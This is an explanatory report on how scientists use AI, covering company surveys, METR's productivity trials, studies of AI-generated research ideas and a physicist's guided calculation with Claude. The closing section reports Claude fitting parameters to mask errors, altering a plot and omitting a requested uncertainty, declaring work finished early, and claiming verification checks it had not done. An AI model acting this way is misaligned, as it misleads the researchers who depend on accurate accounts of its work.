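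OpenAI also distinguished scientists who wanted an idea from those who already had something to work on. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) reports that scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea of their own in about 36% of the messages about ideas, gave it a specific problem to help with in about 35%, and asked it to propose a research question in 23%. Chris Liao, one of the study's authors, said it remained unknown how many of the model's ideas end up in published papers.

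Agents built for research may be changing this division of work. Anthropic separately studied Claude Science, a research product it launched in a test version on 30 June. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model worked with a high degree of autonomy in 73.3% of biology and biomedicine sessions on Claude Science, compared with 23.7% on ordinary Claude. People who choose a specialised agent presumably have jobs they want to delegate, so the difference can't be attributed to the product alone. The autonomy also applied to particular tasks, not to whole research projects.

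OpenAI has published one figure on change over time. Its *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million during 2025, an increase of about 47%. Better models probably contributed, but new customers who had never tried the older ones would also have raised the total. OpenAI repeated the 8.4 million figure when it launched its programme for academics in July 2026, so the published figures don't show whether the number grew during 2026.

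A separate OpenAI analysis covered one month in the summer of 2026. Among scientists in the top fifth of AI use in their field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% among their peers. The heavier users may have learned to trust the model with bigger jobs, or people with bigger computational jobs may use it more.

### Why daily use was higher than in *Nature*'s poll

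Nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey used AI every day, compared with 25% of *Nature*'s respondents three months earlier. Most of the difference probably comes from who answered each survey, since scientists are unlikely to have doubled their daily use over one summer.

Few people in Google's sample avoided AI. Hall reports that 46.6% used it intensively (apparently the daily users), 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes and 7.2% rarely or never. In *Nature*'s poll, 34% never used it. Among Google's respondents who used AI at least sometimes, about half were daily users (46.6/92.8, or 50.2%). If this group had made up only 66% of the sample, as users did in *Nature*'s poll, daily use would have been about 33% (0.66 × 50.2%). The shortage of non-users can therefore account for more than half of the 22-point gap.

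The two samples could differ in this way because people who sign up to answer online questionnaires are comfortable with software, while a poll about AI in a scientific journal gives critics of AI a good reason to reply.

The rest of the gap may come from differences in the questions asked and the countries surveyed. Google's team counted any form of AI, so a structural biologist who runs AlphaFold every day is a daily user even if she never uses a chatbot. *Nature* asked about using AI for research, and some respondents may have thought mainly of chatbots. Google also surveyed only American and British scientists, who may have better access to AI tools than average.

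Google's usage records, which don't depend on the online panels, also suggest heavy use. People in scientific occupations make up a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. However, a small number of very active scientists could produce this result, so it doesn't show how many use Gemini daily. The share of all scientists who use AI daily is probably between 25% and 47%, but that range is uncertain because neither sample was random.

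### Time saved and time spent checking

According to Codreanu and colleagues, scientists estimated that AI saved them just under 7 hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Hall that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

For someone who saves 7 hours and spends a quarter of them checking, the net saving is

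7 − 0.25 × 7 = 5.25 hours.

This lowers the saving in a forty-hour week from 17.5% to about 13%. Someone who spends only a tenth of the saved time on checking keeps 6.3 of the 7 hours.

The published shares also put an upper limit on the average net saving among everyone who saves time. At best, 11% spend none of the saved time on checking, 43% spend a tenth of it and 46% spend a quarter. On average, checking then takes at least 0.43 × 0.10 + 0.46 × 0.25, or about 16%, of the time saved. If each person saves 7 hours, checking takes at least 1.1 hours, which leaves at most 5.9. The actual net saving could be much lower, because "more than a quarter" includes anyone who spends nearly all the saved time on checking.

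This calculation assumes that respondents reported the 7 hours without subtracting the time they spent checking. Some may have already subtracted it, since the question of how much time AI saves can reasonably be answered either way. For them, subtracting it again would understate the time gained.

In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu called this checking the "verification tax" and said its size had surprised him. It was highest in the health and life sciences. A biologist who wants to know whether a predicted protein function is real has to make the protein and test it, while a mathematician can check a proof at her desk. Some of this work would be necessary without AI, since the biologist would still have needed the experiment if she had thought of the function herself. But AI does add work when it cites a reference that doesn't exist, because she would never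 have looked for it otherwise.

About 45% of the scientists OpenAI surveyed said that the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited ChatGPT's value. In the messages, scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after an average of 31.8% of their requests, counting only their next scientific message in the same conversation. They did so more often when the original request needed more scientific expertise.

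The follow-up rate is a poor measure of checking time because it leaves out scientists who run the code or read the cited paper without telling ChatGPT, and includes those who liked the answer and wanted a clearer version. It does support the claim that scientists treat output more cautiously when the subject is harder, or at least that harder requests take more than one attempt.

Researchers tend to give better models harder tasks, whose results can take longer to check, so checking time won't necessarily fall as models improve. Codreanu expects people to keep validating results in the short and medium term even if models become very good, because replication, clinical testing and expert judgement are part of how science works.

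### From faster tasks to faster research

OpenAI's survey measured speed-ups instead of hours. Scientists estimated how long the same amount of work, at the same quality, would have taken without AI, and the average answer was 1.9 times as long. Without the condition about quality, respondents might have compared a careful analysis with a hasty one. The speed-up was largest for coding, at nearly 3 times, and was about 2 times for developing ideas.

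The 1.9 is an average over eight kinds of work. If OpenAI weighted them equally, the six other than coding and ideas must average about 1.7. Such an average can also exaggerate the time saved. Suppose two tasks each take six hours by hand, and AI makes one three times as fast but leaves the other unchanged. The average speed-up is 2. But the two tasks now take eight hours instead of twelve, because the unchanged one still takes six, so the real speed-up is 1.5.

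The same reasoning applies to a scientist's whole job, much of which AI may not affect at all. If AI speeds up a share p of her work by a factor s, and leaves the rest alone, her overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The denominator is the new time as a fraction of the old. With p = 0.4 and s = 1.9, a project that used to take 100 hours has 60 hours that stay the same and 40 that shrink to about 21. It now takes about 81 hours, an overall speed-up of about 1.23. Even if a much faster model cut the 40 hours to zero, the project would still take 60 hours, so the overall speed-up could not exceed about 1.67.

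A share of 40% is only an example, but not an unreasonable one. By SciNet's estimates, which Anthropic used, researchers spend 63.4% of their time on teaching, peer review and other non-research work, and the remaining 36.6% on research. AI can help with some of the teaching, but not with all of the research.

Google's survey also suggests a modest overall gain. If a scientist's week of work used to take forty hours and she now saves seven, her overall speed-up is 40/33, or about 1.21, close to the 1.23 above. So OpenAI's figure, which sounds like a doubling of scientific output, may describe about the same amount of help as Google's seven hours saved per week. Both surveys relied on self-reports from people who are probably keener on AI than most, so they could share the same error.

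Anthropic built an economic model of research to estimate how much output could grow with AI of various abilities, rather than asking its users how much faster they worked. Radar Digital reports that if everyone adopted AI with its current abilities, output would be 1.96 times as high in computing, 2.02 times in statistics and 1.41 times in chemistry. If AI could do every step that isn't physical, output would be 15 to 16 times as high in some computational fields, but only three to four times as high in biology, chemistry and materials science.

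The difference between fields comes mostly from laboratory work, which takes about 40% of researchers' time in the experimental sciences. If laboratory work doesn't speed up and the other 60% goes 1.9 times as fast, the formula gives 1.40, very close to Anthropic's 1.41 for chemistry. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI's 1.9 was an average across fields and Anthropic didn't use this formula.

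In the extreme scenario, where everything except the physical 40% takes no time, the formula gives at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, compared with three to four in Anthropic's model. Anthropic's model holds the research budget constant instead of working hours, which could explain part of the difference if laboratory work costs less than its share of time suggests. The model does not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of hypotheses, and Anthropic's researchers present the results as scenarios, not predictions.

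OpenAI's most quoted result, that 98% of scientists expect AI to speed up discovery, is also about the future. According to EconoTimes, respondents imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, then estimated how much sooner it would come with AI. Of the 250 who answered, 97.6% expected it sooner. About a quarter expected a gain of less than three years, and 72% expected at least three years, including 21.6% who expected seven to ten.

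These expectations go well beyond the gains scientists now report. An overall speed-up of 1.23 would bring a ten-year discovery forward by about two years. Bringing it forward by three years would require a speed-up of 1.43, and by seven years, 3.3. Most respondents must therefore be counting on better models, on wider use of them, or on AI finding approaches that people would have missed. Anthropic's respondents were also optimistic, but they were more divided on a harder question, whether models would carry out entire research projects independently. About 40% believed this would happen by 2030 and about 64% by 2035, while 16% thought it would never happen.

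### The backlog of untested hypotheses

In Google's survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The partial speed-up formula would predict this, because if one stage becomes faster and the next one doesn't, work piles up between them.

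If a laboratory can test four hypotheses a month and AI increases the number it comes up with from four to eight, its backlog grows by four every month. The laboratory makes more discoveries only if the wider choice helps it pick better hypotheses to test.

The quality of the extra hypotheses therefore matters a great deal, but Google's team didn't examine it. Codreanu told Gamble that many of them seemed worth considering. If he is right, the backlog suggests that these laboratories are now limited by how many experiments they can run rather than by a lack of ideas. But scientists may just have more work sorting through hypotheses that are merely plausible. Codreanu hopes AI can help with the sorting by scoring hypotheses on qualities such as novelty and feasibility, though a laboratory would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

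AI may not be the only cause of the backlog. Scientists have always had more ideas than they could test, and money and staff also limit how many experiments they can run. When OpenAI asked its scientists to choose up to three limits on their work, 51.8% chose time or staffing, 43.8% chose funding and 25.5% chose difficulty in validating or reproducing results. Attributing the backlog to AI would require evidence that it had grown less among similar scientists who don't use AI.

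Automated laboratories could reduce the backlog, but so far they can do only a limited range of experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that most of the experiments people can automate are in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Fields that test hypotheses on a computer can avoid most of this delay, although they may run short of computing power or good data.

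AI may also be changing which questions scientists choose to study. Most of Google's respondents reported broader and more ambitious research agendas, yet about half said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both can be true because AI can introduce researchers to methods from distant fields while still making the obvious next experiment the easiest to plan. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, raised a similar concern about OpenAI's results, warning that research may concentrate on the same popular topics if scientists use AI to come up with ideas.

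### How far to trust the companies' figures

All three companies sell the models they studied. Liao, who co-wrote OpenAI's report, is a paid contractor at the company. Co-writers Shan and Chatterji both work there, and Chatterji also holds a post at Duke University. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) notes that OpenAI released the results alongside plans to give more researchers free access. Google's team had more outside members, including some from MIT and several other universities, but Google staff helped lead it.

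The companies don't seem to have kept unwelcome results out of their reports. Google's team put the backlog and the demand for checking in its abstract, and Anthropic reported that scientists make little use of Claude for the work they consider most important. Company authorship may have had more influence on what the reports emphasize. OpenAI's abstract includes the 98% who expect faster discovery but not the 45% who said that checking limited ChatGPT's value. A more basic problem is that outsiders can't repeat the analysis with different definitions because they don't have the companies' records.

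The choice of participants probably distorts the results more than the companies' interests do. OpenAI's scientists had applied for more access to ChatGPT and then agreed to answer questions about AI. People who had tried it and found it useless were unlikely to apply. Anthropic's survey respondents were mainly active AI users, and Google's probably were too. This selection should raise the estimates of time saved and the optimism about discovery. It matters less for the list of tasks people use AI for, since that list was meant to describe users.

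The selection also makes the complaints in these surveys more credible. In a group of volunteers who wanted more ChatGPT, 45% said that checking its output limits its value, and prejudice against the technology is unlikely to explain that. These volunteers also had access to some of the best models available, whereas many respondents to the earlier surveys used free chatbots.

Automatic classification is a weakness in all the analyses of usage records. OpenAI's researchers saw only the labels that software gave to each message, not the messages or replies. This protected unpublished work but meant that nobody could check the labels by hand. Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 invented transcripts with known labels. The classifier was right about the field 83% of the time and the task 69% of the time. Its accuracy on tasks fell to 64% when transcripts that contained the wording of the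 correct label were excluded. Real conversations are probably messier than invented ones, so its accuracy on them may be lower.

An error rate of about a third would make a claim about a single narrow task unreliable. It matters less for broad categories, because a data-cleaning session mislabeled as statistical testing still counts as data analysis. When Anthropic kept only the 60–62% of sessions in which the classifier was most confident, its main correlations changed by no more than 0.04. This is good evidence that the general pattern is stable, but it wouldn't reveal an error that the classifier makes often and with high confidence.

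The most serious limitation is that none of the companies measured scientific output. They did not count finished experiments or correct results, or compare similar researchers with and without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted OpenAI's productivity figures for this reason, saying that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it. Experiments that timed people at work have found that they misjudged how much faster they had become, so both the 7 hours and the 1.9 could be wrong even if every scientist answered honestly.

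## Experiments comparing people's judgements with measured results

In early 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, timed programmers who believed AI was making them faster and found that it was making them slower. At Stanford University, Chenglei Si and colleagues had experts rate AI and human ideas for research on language models, then paid other experts to carry some of them out. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones at first but lost that lead once people had tried them. Both teams tested models that are now old, so their results are better evidence of how well people judge AI than of what it can do today.

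### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and each contained more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

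Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours. For every task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then decided by a simulated coin flip whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and reported how long each one took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

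The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI use was less likely to change what METR counted. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or contributions, which AI can increase without more work getting done.

| Who judged | Effect of AI on time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before each task | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less | 1.25 |
| 34 economists, from a description of the trial | 39% less | 1.64 |
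| 54 machine-learning experts, from the same description | 38% less | 1.61 |
| METR's measurement | 19% more | 0.84 |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but the measured effect was an increase to 119. The 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown could have been trivial. Even with a 2% slowdown, the developers would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

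### How METR calculated the slowdown

The effect METR wanted was the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The raw averages give a slowdown of 34%. However, the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. To allow for this, METR fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so AI could not have influenced them. δ measures how closely actual times followed the forecasts, α is a constant, and ε is what the equation doesn't explain. β is the difference AI made to the logarithm of the time, for tasks that developers expected to take equally long. Converting back from logarithms gives S = e^β − 1,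 so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

The developers reported the times in this calculation themselves, so METR checked them against screen recordings. For the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' reports. The developers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't, where 1 is perfect.

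So the developers could time their work and tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how long a task would have taken them the other way. OpenAI's scientists also had to guess that time.

### Why the developers were slower

METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Four concern the match between the tools and the projects. The developers knew the code so well that they needed little help, and they slowed down more on the kinds of task they had done before. The projects were also large, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. Finally, the AI's output was often unusable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he discarded the result and wrote the code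 himself.

The remaining explanation is that the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Nobody had to use it, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing her down could have stopped. These developers probably carried on because they thought it was helping.

METR found evidence against six explanations, most of which would have meant the experiment was flawed. For example, only 3 of 54 recordings showed developers using AI when METR had forbidden it, and most of the models were among the best available at the time. Ten other explanations remain open. METR also warned that its evidence on each factor comes from small parts of the data and is only suggestive.

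Lack of practice remains a possible explanation. A single developer with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had answered incorrectly and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, so the combined effect for experienced users is roughly zero, though two people are too few to show whether practice helps.

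Another open explanation is that developers accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Ease could also help explain why they felt faster. In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible. Time may well seem to pass faster during these activities than during hard programming.

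### The 2026 follow-up

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report on a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speed-up. The returning developers' 18% is close to the 20% that participants had wrongly believed they were saving in early 2025, but the comparison is rough because six of the original sixteen did not return.

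METR considered the new figures unreliable and probably too low, because AI had become hard to do without. More developers than before declined to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

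Withholding tasks in this way can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would cut four of them to two hours each but make no difference to the other six. AI would save 32 of the 100 hours. If she submits only the other six, METR will measure no saving.

Other problems arose during the work. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Those who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long a task took. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

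METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, although its first trial had shown how misleading their impressions can be. Turning down paid work is stronger evidence than a questionnaire answer, but it shows only that developers preferred to work with AI. Most of the developers in the first trial had also preferred it, even though it slowed them down on average.

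The 19% slowdown is therefore a measurement of AI's effect on programmers in early 2025, not of its current effect. METR itself tried to replace it within months.

### METR's later work on self-reported gains

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable AI made their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value.

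The two answers can differ this much because people use AI for things they would otherwise never have done. Imagine an academic who spends 90% of her week as before and the other 10% on a small website that would have taken her thirty times as long by hand. Her average speed-up is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9.

She would not have made the website without AI, and it hardly improves her research. The same problem can affect the speed-up that OpenAI's scientists reported, because a truthful answer includes work that wasn't worth doing before AI.

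METR also had doubts about the answers on value. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group it looked at, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so people with unusual views on AI may be overrepresented in the sample.

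Respondents' median estimate for March 2025, when the first trial was under way, was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3. That is close to the 1.25 speed-up that the developers in METR's trial mistakenly believed they had. The respondents were different people with different jobs, and some may really have benefited. But after a year of better tools, they evidently still thought the older ones had helped. They expected the figure to reach 2.5 by March 2027, and METR would like to question the same people again to see whether their later reports match their forecasts.

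Even an accurate speed-up on one kind of task leaves the overall gain uncertain. In a note from July, METR (2026) modelled a researcher who divides her time between coding and everything else:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the factor by which her total output grows, β is the share of her time she spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster she now codes. σ measures how well extra code can substitute for her other work. If σ is 0, it can't substitute at all, and the equation becomes the partial speed-up formula applied earlier to scientists' whole jobs.

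Suppose a researcher used to spend 40% of her time coding and now codes three times as fast, which is about what OpenAI's scientists reported. Her output grows by a factor of 1.36 if σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and her other work, is 0. It grows by a factor of 1.8 if σ is 2, because she can then get more done by spending more of her time coding. METR did not know which value fits AI research, so it calculated results for a range of values.

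METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of working time to speed up the same program, which gives a language model extra training. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

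Participants in this design can't hold back the tasks they would hate to do by hand. The design also directly measures the difference between two model generations, which none of the surveys of scientists could do. But it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, and the result may not apply to research where progress is harder to measure than a program's running time.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

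Many scientists say that AI helps them come up with ideas as well as work faster. The quality of an idea is even harder to judge than the time AI saves.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural-language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) to write one research idea each. All the ideas were about prompting (how to phrase instructions to a language model), on topics such as reducing bias and improving factual accuracy. The writers received $300 each, and the best five earned a $1,000 bonus.

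The competing ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released before o1-preview. The agent retrieved related papers and generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic. It then removed duplicates, which left about 200 ideas per topic, and ranked those by comparing them in pairs. Si also picked a second set of 49 AI ideas by hand to see how good the agent's output could be with a better judge.

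A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and in a small test experts could not tell which were human. A panel of 79 researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, produced 298 blind reviews. They scored each idea from 1 to 10:

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
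| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The higher novelty scores for AI ideas were statistically significant in all three of the team's tests, which treated reviews, ideas and reviewers in turn as the unit of analysis. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were small enough to be due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their ideas in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When the team split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half ranked at the top and bottom, the two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 66% and 71.9% for reviewers of finished papers at two large AI conferences.

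Another weakness of the earlier study is that its reviewers could only guess whether an idea would work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that study. Participants chose their preferred topics, and the team then randomly assigned each a human or AI idea without revealing which it was. Participants spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change the details of an idea but not its central method. The team then recruited 58 reviewers to judge the finished projects blind.

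| Average score | 19 human ideas, before | After | 24 AI ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell further than those for the human ideas on all four measures, by between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and these differences were statistically significant. The AI ideas also ended up below the human ideas on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that could be chance. The human lead becomes significant on three of the four measures if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but this overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project are not independent. The study supports the conclusion that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

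The fall came mostly from reviewers being able to see the results. Before the work began, they tended to assume that a method would succeed, and some wrote that they would find it exciting if it did. Afterwards, they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had mentioned before.

Some AI proposals also included plans that were impractical to carry out. One called for recruiting native speakers of different languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas from the analysis did not change the main result.

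Luck may also account for part of the difference. The 24 AI ideas in the second study had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, whereas neither full set of 49 AI ideas averaged more than 5.57. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. When reviewers disagree this much, groups that happen to score unusually high or low tend to score closer to the average when other people rate them. That could explain about 0.7 points (0.43 for the AI ideas and 0.27 for the human ones) of the 1.83-point difference in effectiveness, which would leave more than a point unexplained.

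Both studies tested a single model on a narrow kind of project that is cheap and quick to carry out. They can't show whether a newer model would propose better ideas or describe weak ones more persuasively.

### What applies to scientists' own reports

The strongest reason to apply METR's finding to scientists is that METR's developers were better placed to judge whether AI saved them time. They had just finished the tasks, knew the code from years of work, and had done almost half of the tasks without AI during the same period, yet they still got the direction of the effect wrong. A biologist who has used AI every day for a year has no recent work without it for comparison, so her estimate of the hours it saves deserves at least as much caution.

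In 2025 the developers believed their speed-up was 1.25 when it was actually 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. That factor comes from sixteen programmers and one generation of tools, so it isn't a sound basis for correcting the 1.9 that OpenAI's scientists reported, which it would reduce to about 1.3.

Scientists also use AI for different work. METR's developers were experts on code they had maintained for years, whereas a scientist often turns to AI for something outside her expertise, such as an unfamiliar statistical method. AI helped the developers most with unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used a particular tool for automating code checks said the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Scientists may therefore gain more than the developers did. They may also find the gain harder to estimate, because someone who has never done a task without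 AI has little idea how long it would take.

Self-reports can also leave out other people's time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, the gap came from a bottleneck in code review. Colleagues took longer to review the work, wrote more comments and sent more of it back. A programmer who reported only her own hours would have missed this extra review time. The same could happen in science if a student drafts an analysis in a morning and his supervisor spends the afternoon finding the mistakes.

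Better models could make the error smaller, because people are unlikely to mistake it for a slowdown when AI finishes a week's work in an hour. But they could also make it larger, because people who no longer work without AI gradually lose their sense of how long tasks used to take, and agents that run in the background make it harder to say what counts as working time. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had collected both self-reports and measurements of the same effect from the same people, its own trial of the early-2025 tools.

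The idea studies are relevant to a different claim, Codreanu's view that many of the untested hypotheses in scientists' growing backlogs seemed worth considering. The reviewers in 2024 had a similar impression of the AI's ideas. In the follow-up, their scores before the work began mostly correlated only weakly with the scores afterwards, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to do somewhat worse. These ideas were for prompting methods rather than biology, but a biologist's first impression of a hypothesis still can't replace testing it.

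## Theoretical physicists' reports on successive models

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard University, guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation and concluded that it worked at the level of a second-year graduate student. In May 2026 another physicist, Jacques Distler, described Claude's results as hopeless on a different calculation that he thought any second-year student could do. By November the colleague who had given Claude that calculation was running AI agents day and night. These are self-reports, and several of the physicists have ties to AI companies, but the accounts describe the work, including the mistakes, in far more detail than surveys do.

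### Schwartz's scale and the problem he chose

Schwartz bases his scale on how his department trains theorists. First-year students, whom he calls G1s, mostly take courses. Second-year students, or G2s, begin research on projects that are sure to work, often follow-ups to earlier studies with established methods and a clear endpoint. From the third year, students take on open-ended problems. They choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter and sometimes discover that the original question was wrong.

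He picked a second-year problem because he thought the models could already do all the coursework. If a model failed at a project where he could check every step, it would certainly fail at one that needed creativity and good judgement. He was also confident he could do the calculation himself.

The problem concerned collisions between electrons and their antiparticles, positrons, which throw out a spray of other particles. A number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the spray:

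C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

The three λs add up to 1 and measure how the momentum is spread over three perpendicular directions. If all the particles fly out along one line, one λ is 1 and C is 0. If they fly out evenly in all directions, each λ is 1/3 and C is 1. Three particles always fly out in a plane, so one λ is 0 and C can be at most 3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4. C can exceed 3/4 only if the collision produces at least four particles.

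Physicists predict how often each value of C occurs through a series of approximations. The simplest allows only three particles, so its prediction drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. The next contains terms such as ln²(C − 3/4), which grow without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above, so the prediction stops making sense there. Physicists call this point a Sudakov shoulder. They get a smooth curve by resummation, which means adding up the largest terms from every order of approximation.

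The finished paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), confirms that this was a follow-up project. Schwartz and two colleagues had already worked out the method for two similar measures of shape, so Claude had a close example to follow. The new case still needed some mathematical ingredients that nobody had published.

### Two weeks of text prompts

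Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then tested whether a series of prompts, like a supervisor's instructions to a talented student, could produce it. His rules allowed him only to type text to Claude Code. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on results from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini if he had also obtained those by text prompts.

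Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each wrote a plan and merged the best ideas, and Claude divided the merged plan into 102 tasks in seven stages. It saved the result of each task in a separate file and read its summaries before continuing. Schwartz found that this worked much better than one long conversation, although Claude still declared the first stage finished after 7 of its 14 tasks. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

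The project took two weeks and 110 drafts. *Vibe physics*, Anthropic's edition of Schwartz's essay about the experiment, also lists 270 sessions, 51,248 messages and 50 to 60 hours of human oversight. That is about fifteen messages per minute of Schwartz's time, so most of them must have been the agent's own steps.

### What went wrong and how Schwartz found it

The draft looked professional, but Schwartz found faults when he read it. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude answered that it had been "masking the problem". It had been adjusting parameters until the theoretical curves matched the simulations, instead of looking for the errors that made them differ.

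A later plot included an uncertainty band, which shows how far off the prediction might be. Schwartz had asked for three kinds of uncertainty, but Claude left one out as too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz thought the plot looked too good, and he realised then that he would have to check every step himself.

The most serious mistake was in the paper's central formula, on which all the later results depended. The formula splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately, for the original high-energy collision, each of three jets of particles, and low-energy radiation. Claude had copied something from a different physical system without adapting it. The result looked natural, and even Schwartz didn't notice the mistake immediately. He took hours to confirm that the treatment of the jets was wrong. When he pointed this out and told Claude to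 derive that part from first principles, Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results that depended on it.

Claude also reported checks it had not done. When Schwartz asked it to verify that its formulas agreed with the simpler approximations, it produced documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. The draft also included a claim, without any derivation, about how low-energy radiation changes C. When Schwartz told Claude to start from scratch, Claude found that the effect depended on the square of the radiation's momentum out of the plane, whereas the draft had assumed a simple proportion.

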